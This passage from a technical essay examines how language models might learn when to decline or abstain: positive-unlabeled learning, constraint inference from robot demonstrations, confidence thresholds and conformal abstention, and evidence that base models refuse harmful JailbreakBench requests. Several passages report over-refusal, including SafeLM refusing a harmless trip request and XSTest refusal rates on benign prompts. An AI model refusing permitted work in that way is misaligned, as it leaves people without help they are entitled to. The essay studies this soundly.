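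Another option is to ignore the rates and assume that some available policy separates the two classes perfectly. The best policy then answers every demonstrated prompt and as few prompts in the pool as possible. If each policy must treat all questions in a group the same way, the 60 tax answers are enough to make the learner answer all tax questions, despite the shortage of tax experts. The Welsh questions remain a problem because no demonstration forces the learner to answer them.

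Two-step methods are a more flexible version of this approach. They pick the pool examples that look least like any labelled positive, then train a classifier with these as the negatives. One method hides some labelled positives in the pool as "spies", trains a classifier, and treats only the examples that score below every spy as negatives. How well these methods work depends on what counts as similar. For example, the Welsh question about soup is close to the cooking demonstrations in meaning but not in wording.

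### How many prompts deserve an answer

The example assumed $c=0.3$. In general, $c$ is the share of all prompts that annotators answered, divided by the share that deserve an answer (the *class prior*). Annotators answered 660 of the 4,000 prompts, or 16.5%, but the data don't show how many deserve an answer. If $c$ is 0.3, 55% of prompts do. If $c$ is 0.6, 50%, 50%, 10% and 0% of the prompts in the four groups deserve an answer, or 27.5% of all prompts. Both values of $c$ predict the same demonstrations, so collecting more of them won't show which is right. The data rule out any $c$ below 0.3, because more than 100% of cooking questions would then deserve an answer.

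Jain, White and Radivojac (2016), in *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data*, prove that the class prior is unidentifiable in general, because the negatives may include a portion with exactly the same distribution as the positives. When $c$ is 0.6, for instance, the prompts to decline include 500 on cooking, 500 on mathematics and 100 on tax, the same proportions as in the prompts to answer. Jain and colleagues get a unique solution by requiring that neither class's distribution be a mixture that contains the other's. If all the labels are correct, this amounts to choosing the largest class prior consistent with the data, which is 55% here. They point out that the requirement does not limit what the model can represent, but it is still a convention for choosing between explanations that fit equally well, and for an assistant it favours answering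 over declining.

Bekker and Davis list four assumptions that make the class prior identifiable, from the strongest to the weakest:

- The two classes do not overlap, so no kind of prompt is sometimes acceptable and sometimes not.
- Some values of the recorded features guarantee a positive, as would be the case if every prompt tagged "cooking" deserved an answer.
- Some region of purely positive prompts exists, but it may take an arbitrary function to pick it out.
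- The distribution of negatives is not a mixture that contains the distribution of positives.

A developer could probably check the second of these by reading a few hundred cooking questions. If all of them deserve an answer, the demonstration rate for cooking is $c$. But this doesn't show that the same $c$ applies to tax law. A wrong SCAR assumption therefore seems a more serious obstacle to learning when to decline than an unknown class prior.

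Teisseyre and colleagues propose a statistical test of SCAR that requires the class prior to be known. The test ranks the pool by how likely each example is to have a label, then adds the highest-ranked examples to the labelled ones until the set reaches the number of positives implied by the class prior. It then repeatedly assigns artificial labels at random within this set and checks whether the real labels are more unevenly spread than the artificial ones.

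In the example, the result depends entirely on the class prior, the share of prompts that deserve an answer. A developer who knows that this share is 75% gets a set with 1,000 prompts each on cooking, mathematics and tax. Random labelling would give each group about 220 labels, but the real counts are 300, 300 and 60, so the test rejects SCAR. A developer who believes the share is 55% gets a set with 1,000 prompts on cooking, 1,000 on mathematics and 200 on tax. Random labelling would then give about 300, 300 and 60 labels, which matches the real counts, so SCAR passes. Teisseyre and colleagues note that, in practice, researchers usually replace the known class prior with an estimate. If that estimate itself relied on SCAR and the cooking questions, it would be 55%, and the test would miss the shortage of tax experts.

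### A pool that only roughly matches deployment

With a pool drawn from exactly the prompts that an assistant will meet, the worst-case impossibility results no longer apply. Denis showed in 1998 that any class a learner can learn from labelled examples of both kinds is also learnable from positives and such a pool. Developers often have only an approximate pool, though, such as prompts from an older product or a public collection. Lee and colleagues prove that an approximate pool can be enough. Their condition is that for every set $S$ of prompts,

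$$\mathcal{D}^{\star}(S)\leq\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathcal{D}(S)^{1/q},$$

where $\mathcal{D}^{\star}$ is the distribution of prompts in deployment, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of the pool, and $\sigma\leq 1$ and $q\geq 1$ are known constants. With $q=1$, a kind of prompt that makes up 10% of deployment must make up at least $10\%\times\sigma$ of the pool. The pool may also contain any amount of material that users never send. If half of it comes from deployment and half is junk, the condition holds with $\sigma=1/2$.

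Under this condition, every class with finite VC dimension $d$ is learnable from positives. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the learner needs about

$$\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{(\varepsilon\sigma)^{2q}}$$

demonstrations and as many pool prompts to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$. With $q=1$, halving the error takes four times as many examples. A poor pool is expensive: if only 1% of it comes from deployment, the bound is 10,000 times higher than for a perfect one.

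The circle of 100,000 prompts, where one forbidden prompt might make up half of deployment, shows why a pool helps. With $\sigma=1/2$ and $q=1$, the forbidden prompt makes up at least a quarter of the pool but never appears among the 1,000 demonstrations. Among the policies that answer every demonstrated prompt, the learner picks the one that answers the least of the pool. If nothing else in the pool is as common as the forbidden prompt, that policy's line cuts it off. Under the same rule, the learner declines little if no prompt is forbidden and the pool is spread evenly, because the line can cut off only an arc between two neighbouring demonstrations, and the widest such arc usually contains less than 1% of the prompts.

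A single search can go wrong when the pool contains prompts that no user ever sends. If one such prompt makes up 40% of the pool, the learner may use its line to exclude that prompt and still answer the forbidden one. Lee and colleagues' algorithm therefore repeats the search on the part of the pool where its policy may still be wrong, then answers a prompt only if every policy it found would answer it. Treating the whole pool as negative and minimising mistakes can also fail if the pool differs from deployment.

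Their condition allows the pool to differ from the deployment prompts, but the demonstrations must be a random sample of the deployment prompts that deserve an answer, which is the SCAR assumption again. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the developer who hired too few tax experts, however good the pool is.

### Routes the expert passed over

The learner doesn't know why annotators skipped the tax questions. Roboticists can often tell reluctance from lack of interest because they know what the expert was trying to achieve. If an expert drives a robot the long way round a room instead of straight across, something was probably in the way. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) turn this inference into an algorithm in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*. They assume that the expert takes the best permitted route and that the learner knows how the expert ranks routes. Any better route that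 the robot could physically have taken must then break a rule that the learner hasn't been told about.

The algorithm generates such routes by making random changes to the demonstration and keeping the more efficient results. It then looks for a map of forbidden places that leaves all the demonstrated routes open and blocks every more efficient one. From a more efficient route, the algorithm can infer only that at least one place along it is forbidden, so it also tries changing a single point of the demonstration to identify the forbidden place exactly.

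Chou and colleagues test the idea on a grid of 25 cells with a U-shaped forbidden region. Each cell may be safe or forbidden, giving about 34 million possible maps. The cells visited in one demonstration reduce these to 262,144, and adding the more efficient routes that the demonstrator didn't take reduces them to 11,648. After four demonstrations, the visited cells alone leave 256 maps, and adding the untaken routes leaves three. Those three can't be told apart because no task has a more efficient route through just one of the two uncertain cells.

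The learner can be certain that a place is forbidden only if it lies within one step of the forbidden region's edge, since any route to the interior also crosses the edge. If the expert's route was already straight, no shorter one exists, so the learner finds out nothing. Real experts also waste effort, so a better route they didn't take may still be allowed. For human drivers in a simulator, Chou and colleagues therefore treated a route as certainly forbidden only if its cost was less than 90% of the demonstrated route's, and gave routes between 90% and 100% a lower probability of being forbidden.

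Later methods learn the constraint with a neural network, and they tend to forbid too much. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, where they describe the problem as a game between two players. One looks for the most rewarding behaviour that the constraint allows, and the other looks for the constraint that best separates this behaviour from the expert's. If the first player tries a bit of everything, the second does best by forbidding every state that the expert didn't visit, whether or not it was unsafe.

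Kim and colleagues address this by learning one constraint from several tasks. An expert who makes toast has no reason to open the dishwasher, but an expert who clears the table does, and neither breaks the plates. They tested the approach on demonstrations of a simulated four-legged robot making ten different journeys in a maze. A network trained on one journey learned false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten networks separately and combining their outputs didn't work either, but a single network trained on all ten journeys approximately recovered the real walls.

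In theory, recovering a constraint exactly requires as many suitably different experts as there are combinations of states and actions, which is rarely practical. Doing well on average on new tasks is much easier if they come from the same source as the old ones, because the number of tasks required then grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints.

Methods of this sort often explore by trial and error or use recordings that include violations, and both can be dangerous with a real machine. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, October 2026) presents CF-KKT, a method that learns from safe demonstrations only. It first fits a model of how the robot moves. It then alters the expert's actions slightly, predicts the outcomes with the model, and keeps the alterations that should have earned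 more reward than the expert did, including reward still to come. It trains a neural network to mark these predicted improvements as forbidden. A short proof justifies this by showing that if the expert's behaviour was the best permitted, anything better must break the constraint somewhere.

In four simulated mazes, CF-KKT inferred the forbidden regions more accurately than an earlier method, ICSDICE, even though ICSDICE also had data from behaviour that could break the constraint. The overlap between the inferred and real regions averaged 71% of their combined area for CF-KKT and 43% for ICSDICE. On five simulated robots, CF-KKT reduced violations by 35% to 97% relative to ICSDICE, but earned less reward on three of them. The proof assumes a perfect expert and a perfect model of the robot. These experiments had neither, so the inference seems to tolerate some error. Both the proof and the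 main experiments rely on a known reward.

Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, connect this work with PU learning. The demonstrated states are their labelled positives, and the states on more rewarding routes are the unlabelled pool. They reject SCAR as unrealistic here because it would require the expert and the reward-seeking robot to visit permitted states about equally often. Their two-step method instead treats a pool state as forbidden if its distance from every demonstration exceeds a threshold the user chooses. With a threshold of zero, nearly everything the expert didn't do becomes forbidden, which is the mistake Kim and colleagues describe.

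### What language models would need

For refusal, the natural pool is a log of the prompts that annotators could have answered. Ordinary SFT ignores the prompts they read and skipped, because its loss has no term for them.

The pool could also consist of completions, such as several samples from the base model for each prompt. But Lee and colleagues point out that invalid text has no natural distribution, so a developer would have to choose where the samples came from. This choice would affect which limits the model could infer.

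SFT makes completions that are missing from the data less probable, which is the opposite of what is needed when the missing completions are refusals. In this it resembles the crudest form of PU learning, which treats every unlabeled example as negative. Answer-only data have no requests for poisons among the prompts, which is a reason to decline such requests, and no refusals among the completions, which looks like a reason never to refuse. The SFT loss is affected only by the missing refusals.

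A learner that had the pool would still need to know why annotators skipped a prompt, and the robotics work suggests a way to tell. Suppose a developer pays two dollars per answer and lets annotators pick prompts from a list. A tax question takes 40 minutes to answer, a recipe takes five, and a scam message aimed at an elderly person takes two. Annotators may skip the tax question just because it pays badly for the time, but those who skip the scam message give up the best hourly rate on the list, which suggests that they think it is wrong to write. A varied group of annotators would help in the same way as Kim and colleagues' ten journeys. If the group includes accountants and Welsh speakers, somebody will answer the tax and Welsh questions, and whatever everyone skips is more likely to be off limits.

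The same inference could work within an answer. Someone asks how to get a deposit back from a landlord, and the annotator drafts a firm letter, although a forged receipt might have worked faster. A learner that could rank completions by how well they serve the user could detect that the annotator passed over a more effective one. However, path length can be computed from a map, while a measure of how useful a text is usually comes from people comparing good and bad completions. Those comparisons are graded data, so a developer who needs them is no longer relying on good examples alone.

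Robots also have an advantage because they must cross the edge of a forbidden region to reach its middle, so a robot that knows the edge can stay out of the whole region. A user can ask an assistant for a nerve agent in the first message, without asking any borderline chemistry questions beforehand, so the assistant has to recognise the middle of the region too.

The argument is weaker for abstention, because when annotators skip questions they cannot answer, the gaps reflect their knowledge and not the model's. To learn its own limits by PU learning, the model would need labelled examples of questions it can answer correctly, and someone would have to check its answers to find them.

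A brief search found no study that applies PU learning to refusal or abstention in language models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), a study of how individual training examples affect abstention, doesn't include PU learning among the main approaches to abstention. It lists uncertainty estimation, calibration, probing of internal representations, prompting and further training with abstention in mind.

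The closest application is to models that judge other models' answers. *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) treats human comparisons as labelled positives and the judge's unreviewed verdicts as the pool. The method matches a fixed fraction of the pool to the human comparisons it most resembles, and reverses the verdicts that match poorly. This brought the judges closer to human preferences. But the theoretical guarantee holds only if the matched fraction is no larger than the true share of sound verdicts in the pool. That share is a class prior, so it can't be determined from the data without one of the extra assumptions.

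## The view that declining can be computed from confidence

In selective prediction, the training data doesn't need to show when to abstain. The developer trains a model on answers in the usual way, estimates how likely each new answer is to be right, and has the system reply "I don't know" when the estimate falls below a threshold. The lookup table for birthdays was a simple case, with a missing record in place of low confidence. The hard part is finding an estimate that predicts errors, which usually requires some examples of wrong answers.

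### When declining costs less than answering

C. K. Chow published the best rule for declining in 1970. Suppose that a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1, and declining costs $c$. If the model's likeliest answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving that answer costs $1-p$ on average. Declining is therefore cheaper when

$$1-p>c,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p<1-c.$$

With $c=0.2$, the system should answer only if it is at least 80% likely to be right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability doesn't matter above that threshold, so the decision is the same at 88% as at 96%. The penalty for declining, $c$, can also differ between prompts, as it does in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), so a question that needs some answer immediately can have a lower threshold.

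Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions. It has a 95% chance of being right on 500 of them, 85% on 200, 60% on another 200, and 20% on the last 100. The penalty for declining is 0.2.

| Questions answered | Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | undefined | 200 |
| The 95% group | 50% | 25 | 5.0% | 125 |
| The 95% and 85% groups | 70% | 55 | 7.9% | 115 |
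| All but the 20% group | 90% | 135 | 15.0% | 155 |
| All | 100% | 215 | 21.5% | 215 |

Chow's rule gives the lowest total penalty here by answering only the two groups above 80%. But if the model were overconfident and gave the third group a probability of 90%, the system would answer those questions too, and the total penalty would rise from 115 to 155. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only for someone who knows the exact probabilities, which nobody does in practice.

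The costs can be just as hard to estimate. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) give the example of assigning a cost to an autopilot handing control back to the driver. They instead use the risk–coverage curve, from a framework that El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener set out in 2010. The curve shows the selective risk at each level of coverage as the threshold moves. In the table, the risk rises from 5% at half coverage to 21.5% at full coverage. The curve depends only on how the system ranks its answers, so an overconfident model can still have a good curve if its wrong answers rank below its right ones.

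### Thresholds with a guarantee

To use such a curve, a developer has to pick a threshold from a limited number of checked answers, and a threshold that looks safe on those may have been lucky. Geifman and El-Yaniv start with a trained image classifier and a set of labelled images that it has not seen. They rank the images by the classifier's highest output probability and search for a threshold that meets a target error rate. For each threshold they try, they count the $m$ images above it and the $k$ errors among those, then solve for the error rate $b$ at which so few errors would have probability $\delta$:

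$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{m}{j}\,b^{j}(1-b)^{m-j}=\delta .$$

The true error rate exceeds $b$ with probability at most $\delta$. For example, if 300 images clear the threshold and the classifier classifies all of them correctly, $b$ is about 1% for $\delta=5\%$. The search tries several thresholds, so the method divides $\delta$ among them.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the classifier was right 93.5% of the time when it labelled everything. Geifman and El-Yaniv set a target of 1% error with 99.9% confidence, using about 5,000 images to choose the threshold. Of the other 5,000 or so, the system answered 78.6% and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a 5% error target, it answered 96%.

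One flaw in this method is that selective risk doesn't always fall as the threshold rises, since a model's most confident answers may include some of its worst. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, point out that the search can therefore miss a threshold that meets the target. (The bound still holds for the threshold it does return, but may be higher than the developer wanted.) Their own method counts wrong answers as a share of all prompts, including the declined ones, and this share can only fall as the threshold rises. With $n$ checked prompts, they take the lowest threshold at which

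$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}+1}{n+1}\leq\alpha .$$

For $n=999$ and $\alpha=5\%$, the threshold may let through at most 49 wrong answers. The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the possibility that the answer to the next prompt is wrong. On average over checked sets and new prompts, the system gives a wrong answer to at most 5% of prompts.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it counts errors as a share of all prompts, including those the system declines. A system that answers only 100 of 1,000 prompts and gets 40 of them wrong has an error rate of 4% by this count, even though 40% of the answers it gives are wrong.

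The guarantee also assumes that the checked prompts and the new one are exchangeable, meaning any order of them is equally likely. This fails if users start asking about something new. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, drop the assumption and adjust the threshold after every reply, using a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from the user. The method therefore only works if somebody keeps grading the answers. Each rating gives information about many thresholds. If an answer with confidence 0.7 was wrong, the model would have made the same mistake at any threshold up to 0.7. They prove that the number of wrong answers beyond the permitted share grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, even if an adversary picks the questions.

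### Learning to abstain without examples of abstaining

A threshold leaves the model unchanged. Schuster objects that threshold systems don't really learn to abstain, because the programmer tells them when to. She describes an alternative in which abstention is one of the outputs the model can learn to give, and there are two ways to train it.

In labelled abstention, the training data include cases marked "abstain", such as blurred photographs in a set of dog pictures. Fine-tuning a language model on "I don't know" targets works the same way. The drawbacks, according to Schuster, are that marking the cases takes time and that people often can't tell which ones a machine will find hard.

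With unlabelled abstention, every training case has an ordinary label rather than "abstain", and the model learns when to abstain through the loss function. The loss is 1 for a wrong label, 0 for a right one, and a fixed $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 for abstaining, regardless of the true label. Schuster's example is a classifier for breast tumours with $\alpha=0.2$. Suppose that 60% of the training tumours with certain measurements are malignant and 40% are benign. Calling them all malignant gives an average loss of 0.4, so the model does better to abstain. Where 95% are malignant, the same diagnosis gives an average loss of only 0.05, so the model does better to make it. The model ends up following Chow's rule with $c=\alpha$. The abstention loss has to be lower than the expected loss of a random guess, which is 0.5 with two possible labels, or the model will never abstain.

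This is a counterexample to the claim that a learner has to see abstention to learn it, but it requires a model that still makes mistakes. A large network can memorise its training labels, which leaves no errors on the training set for abstention to prevent. The useful errors are those on unseen examples, so Geifman and El-Yaniv used fresh images to set their threshold.

### Where the wrong answers come from

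Every label in the tumour data is correct, but each one also identifies a wrong answer, because there are only two possible labels and "malignant" means "not benign". Whenever a question has exactly one right answer, a good example marks all the other answers as wrong. A person's birthday, for example, rules out 364 other dates. A developer can therefore turn answer-only data into graded data by holding back some of the questions, letting the model answer them, and checking its answers against the key, without anyone grading them by hand.

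The theorems about learning from good examples alone do not cover this case, because their learners have no rule that makes one correct string exclude another. Kalai and colleagues use the same shortcut in a proof. They imagine a classifier trained to tell valid statements from errors, using a mixture of half correct statements and half random wrong ones. For birthdays, drawing dates at random easily produces the wrong half. They then show that a language model can serve as such a classifier if a statement counts as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above some threshold. If the model is well calibrated, its rate of false statements is at least twice this classifier's error rate, apart from a small correction. Their bound for birthdays follows from this.

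The shortcut fails when a question has several right answers. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues give the example "Tell me a European capital." If the answer key has "Paris", a simple comparison marks "London" as an error. The developer therefore needs a way to judge whether two answers are equally good, and the researchers found that which method works depends on the kind of text. For short trivia answers, they counted how many words of the reference appeared in the model's answer, and a check of 100 answers by hand found no marking mistakes. On a set with longer answers, the same method made 13 mistakes in 100, and a common alternative that also penalises extra words made 45. They switched to asking a language model to rate the similarity of the two texts from 1 to 10. With a pass mark of 7, this method made four mistakes in 100, but they had to read the answers themselves to measure that.

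For many requests to an assistant, even a perfect comparison wouldn't help. One good letter to a landlord is very little evidence of which other letters are bad, so somebody has to grade the model's letter.

Good examples alone can still control one kind of error, which is giving up on a problem that has an answer. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) decide when a model should give up on an unanswerable problem by counting phrases such as "impossible to determine" in its reasoning. They stop the model when these phrases become too frequent. To set the limit, they run the model on answerable problems and record the highest frequency it reaches on each. With 99 problems and a tolerance of 5%, the limit is the 95th of these values in ascending order. The model then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the limit on a new answerable problem of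 the same kind.

This caps over-refusal by calibrating only on answerable problems. It doesn't guarantee that the model will stop on any unanswerable problem, because a limit so high that the model never stopped would also meet the 5% tolerance. The method is useful because of its list of phrases, which Xie and colleagues built by comparing reasoning on 400 school mathematics problems with reasoning on the same problems after removing some of the information. The method therefore still uses negative examples, but before the calibration step.

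### How well confidence predicts errors

Unlike a classifier, which gives a probability for each label, a language model gives one for each wording. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" divide the probability of one answer between them, and longer wordings get less of it. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on models of that time. When the models chose from a list of options, the probability of the chosen option predicted errors fairly well, and better in stronger models. When they wrote out their answers, probability per token predicted errors poorly, and no better in stronger models.

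Researchers have tried several ways around this. One is to sample several answers, group those that mean the same thing, and treat a wide spread of meanings, measured by *semantic entropy*, as a sign of doubt. Another is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is right, and use the probability the model gives to "True" as its confidence. A third is to train a *probe*, a small classifier that learns from graded answers which patterns in the model's internal activations accompany mistakes.

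The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), semantic entropy with the same one-billion-parameter model reached 0.77 on one set of questions and 0.54 on another. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that grouping answers by meaning also adds the errors of the model that compares them, especially where it is unclear whether two answers are equivalent.

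*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that confidence measures have a more systematic weakness on questions that invite common misconceptions, such as the belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Across four models, the probability of "True", the entropy of the next token and the semantic entropy all had an AUROC between 0.44 and 0.64, while probes reached 0.80 to 0.94. A model that has absorbed a misconception repeats it with confidence, so its samples give the same wrong answer. On three ordinary question sets with one of these models, the probability of "True" did about as well as the internal method, at 0.93 to 0.95. Cho and colleagues supplied both the right and the wrong answers in these tests, so the results may not carry over to text that a model writes itself.

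On models' own answers, the advantage of probes is less consistent. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025) compared probes with an entropy measure on five models and three question sets. A simple probe scored 0.88 against entropy's 0.80 for Vicuna 7B, but 0.66 against 0.70 for Llama 3.1 8B. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), two probes scored below a simple rule based on length in all 20 runs, though they had learned from grades that marked some correct answers as wrong.

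Most of these models have between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, so the exact figures may not apply to current assistants. The problem with misconceptions is more likely to apply, because any method that checks only for low confidence will miss errors the model makes with high confidence.

### How many graded answers it takes

Karbasi and colleagues left open how many labelled errors a detector needs. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict whether an answer was right, and found that about 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat methods that use none. Adding more brought smaller gains after about 5,000. The resulting predictors also gave lower confidence to questions with no answer, although they were trained mostly on questions with known answers.

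More recent probes need fewer graded answers. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, tested 19 kinds of internal signal on seven question sets and found that performance became useful at around 128 to 256 graded answers. Cho and colleagues got 90% of the full result for the smallest GPT-2 model from 25 examples, but that result was an AUROC of 0.69, which means the method would rank about three pairs in ten in the wrong order.

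These numbers hold for test questions similar to the training questions. When Cho and colleagues trained probes on misconceptions alone and tested them on three other sets, the average AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.66. A score below 0.5 means that the probe tends to score the wrong answer higher. Training on several sets together raised the average to between 0.73 and 0.91 for five instruction-tuned models. Srey and colleagues applied probes trained on short questions to individual claims in longer texts about people, books, cities and other subjects. The best probes were competitive with methods that sample five answers, but on some subjects they were close to guessing. A developer may therefore need a few hundred grades for each of the many kinds of request an assistant receives.

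These predictors may also depend only partly on what a particular model knows. Kapoor and colleagues found that Mistral 7B could learn to predict the errors of LLaMA-2 7B better than LLaMA-2 7B could itself. When they replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones and kept the original grades, the predictor got worse but still did about as well as a probe, so part of what it learned must have been which questions tend to be hard. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) uses this by training one model on graded answers from eight others. Such a predictor can work well on average but still make a system decline an obscure question that its model can answer.

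### Handing the decision to someone else

Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to declining, but the penalty for passing a case to a pathologist depends on how reliable the pathologist is. Learning to defer accounts for that reliability during training. David Madras and colleagues proposed it in 2018, and in 2020 Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag gave a loss function for training the classifier and the decision to defer together. If consulting the pathologist carries no extra penalty, the system should defer whenever the pathologist is more likely than the system to be right.

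Suppose the system diagnoses 90% of common tumours and 75% of rare ones correctly, while the pathologist diagnoses 97% and 70% correctly. The system should refer the common tumours to the pathologist and diagnose the rare ones itself. A confidence threshold of 80% would make it do the opposite.

To learn this, the system needs the pathologist's own diagnosis for each training case along with the true one. Good completions contain only the true one. If the pathologist wrote them, the pathologist always agrees with the record and appears never to make a mistake, so the system learns to defer every case. The true diagnosis has to come from another source, such as a later operation. For a general assistant, a developer would need similar records for every person or system that might take over, including their mistakes.

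### Confidence and harm

None of these methods can determine when a system should refuse. A current model can be 99% sure that it has written a convincing message to trick an elderly person, and under Chow's rule that confidence is a reason to send it. The rule would withhold a poison recipe only if the recipe was probably wrong. As models improve, they will become more confident in harmful answers like these, so the rule will withhold fewer of them.

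Schuster lists two reasons for a classifier to abstain: a case may fit several labels, or it may be unlike anything in the training data. The second needs no grades, but it may be a poor basis for refusal because it also applies to the Welsh question about soup and may not apply to a dangerous request written like a chemistry exercise.

A developer could count harmful answers as wrong and keep the rest of the method. A predictor could still learn to estimate the chance that an answer is incorrect or harmful. However, the answer key would no longer be enough to identify all the negative examples. The developer can use it to find incorrect answers to a chemistry question, but a harmful answer can be correct and match the key, so someone has to label it as harmful.

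## The view that pretraining already teaches when to decline

On this view, a base model has already learned from pretraining text when people decline, so fine-tuning needs only a few examples of declining, or none, to bring the behaviour out. Pretraining text covers which requests are harmful, in sources such as forum rules, advice columns and reports of fraud trials. It also includes conversations in which someone refuses a request, and many passages in which people admit they don't know something. LIMA grew out of a more general version of the idea, that a model gets nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and fine-tuning mainly sets the style of its replies.

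The impossibility results don't rule out this view, because they apply to learners that start with no information about when to decline. Suppose that after pretraining, a model assigns 95% probability to a helpful assistant refusing requests for poisons, and 5% to it answering everything. A thousand good answers about cooking are equally likely in either case, so an ideal learner would still assign 95% after seeing them. The answers only have to establish that the model is writing as a helpful assistant rather than as some other character, such as a villain in a novel. Real fine-tuning is not an ideal learner and may weaken the expectation of refusal. More fundamentally, the view fails if base models don't have that expectation to begin with.

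### Base models that refuse

In September 2024, researchers gave 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, to three base models: Qwen 1.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (9 billion) and LLaMA 1 (7 billion). Since a base model only continues text, they formatted each request as a user's turn in a conversation and let the model write the assistant's turn. They counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and the chat models built from them refused 90%.

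Counting phrases is a crude way to measure refusal because it misses refusals worded unusually and includes replies like "I'm sorry, I don't understand", which involve no judgment about harm. LLaMA 1 gave many replies of this kind. The 48% also covers only harmful requests, so it can't show that the models refused those more often than harmless ones.

Another objection is that the models may have learned to refuse from chatbots. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 were released after ChatGPT's replies had begun to spread across the web. Few people begin a sentence with "As an AI", so refusals that do probably derive from chatbot text. Developers also shape the pretraining data. The technical report for Qwen 2 describes adding instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models, and the one for Gemma 2 describes filtering out unsafe text. Qwen 1.5's data are not public. If chatbot transcripts explain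 the refusals, these base models did learn from demonstrations of refusal, during pretraining.

LLaMA 1 is a better test because its pretraining data predate ChatGPT, and it still refused about half of the requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, unlike the long moral explanations of its chat version. Pythia 12B, another base model, was trained on the Pile, a documented collection of text, and refused only 13%. When the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite assistant, Pythia refused every harmful request, though many of its refusals were claims that it lacked the ability to help. Base models can therefore learn to refuse without chatbot text, but how often they refuse depends heavily on the character described in the prompt.

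Developers can also add caution to pretraining. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that inserting reflections on safety into the pretraining text cut the success rate of attacks on a base model from 9.9% to 2.9%, or to 1.0% with a variant of the method. This shows that pretraining can make a model safer before any fine-tuning, but it is weak evidence about ordinary web text because the reflections were added deliberately. Such caution can also lead a model to refuse harmless requests. SafeLM, a model used for comparison, refused one about a trip to Japan on the grounds that a Shakespearean style was inappropriate.

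### Refusals without their prompts

A cleaner test would train a model to produce refusals without showing it which prompts they belong to. An, Kim and Kim (2024) did this with Response Tuning in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*. They deleted the prompts from ordinary fine-tuning sets and trained base models on the responses. The loss is the same as in SFT, but the model predicts each response with only a marker for the start of the assistant's turn in place of the prompt. The model can learn what an assistant sounds like, but the data don't show which request each response answers.

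The models could nevertheless follow instructions. Human raters found 5% of the untuned Llama 3.1 8B's replies acceptable. After the model was trained on LIMA's responses without the prompts, they found 87% acceptable, compared with 93% when the training included the prompts. So the model must already have been able to match a reply to a request.

To study refusal, An and colleagues trained models on 1,000 ordinary responses plus up to 500 refusals, again without prompts. They tested the models on several sets of harmful requests and on XSTest, which pairs unsafe prompts with harmless ones in similar words, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. The pairing makes it harder to score well by reacting to alarming words. The table gives the XSTest results for models trained on LIMA's responses. Each cell shows the share of unsafe prompts refused, then the share of harmless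 prompts refused.

| Base model | No refusals added, prompts removed | 500 refusals added, prompts removed | 500 refusals added, prompts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% / 12% | 92% / 29% | 82% / 13% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 35% / 14% | 79% / 20% | 83% / 16% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16% / 7% | 45% / 18% | 70% / 14% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% / 5% | 41% / 4% | 74% / 9% |

Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 9B refused unsafe prompts far more often than harmless ones, even though no training example had shown them which kind of prompt to refuse. A model that had learned only the wording of refusals would refuse both kinds about equally often. This result is some of the best evidence that a base model has already learned when to refuse as well as how.

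Most of the refusals gave a reason, for example that the assistant cannot explain how to commit a crime, so the training data stated part of the rule. But the model still had to recognise that a new prompt was asking for help with a crime, and it can only have learned that in pretraining. Llama 3.1 already refused 57% of unsafe prompts when An and colleagues added no refusals, although LIMA itself contains a few refusals and chatbot text may have reached Llama's pretraining data.

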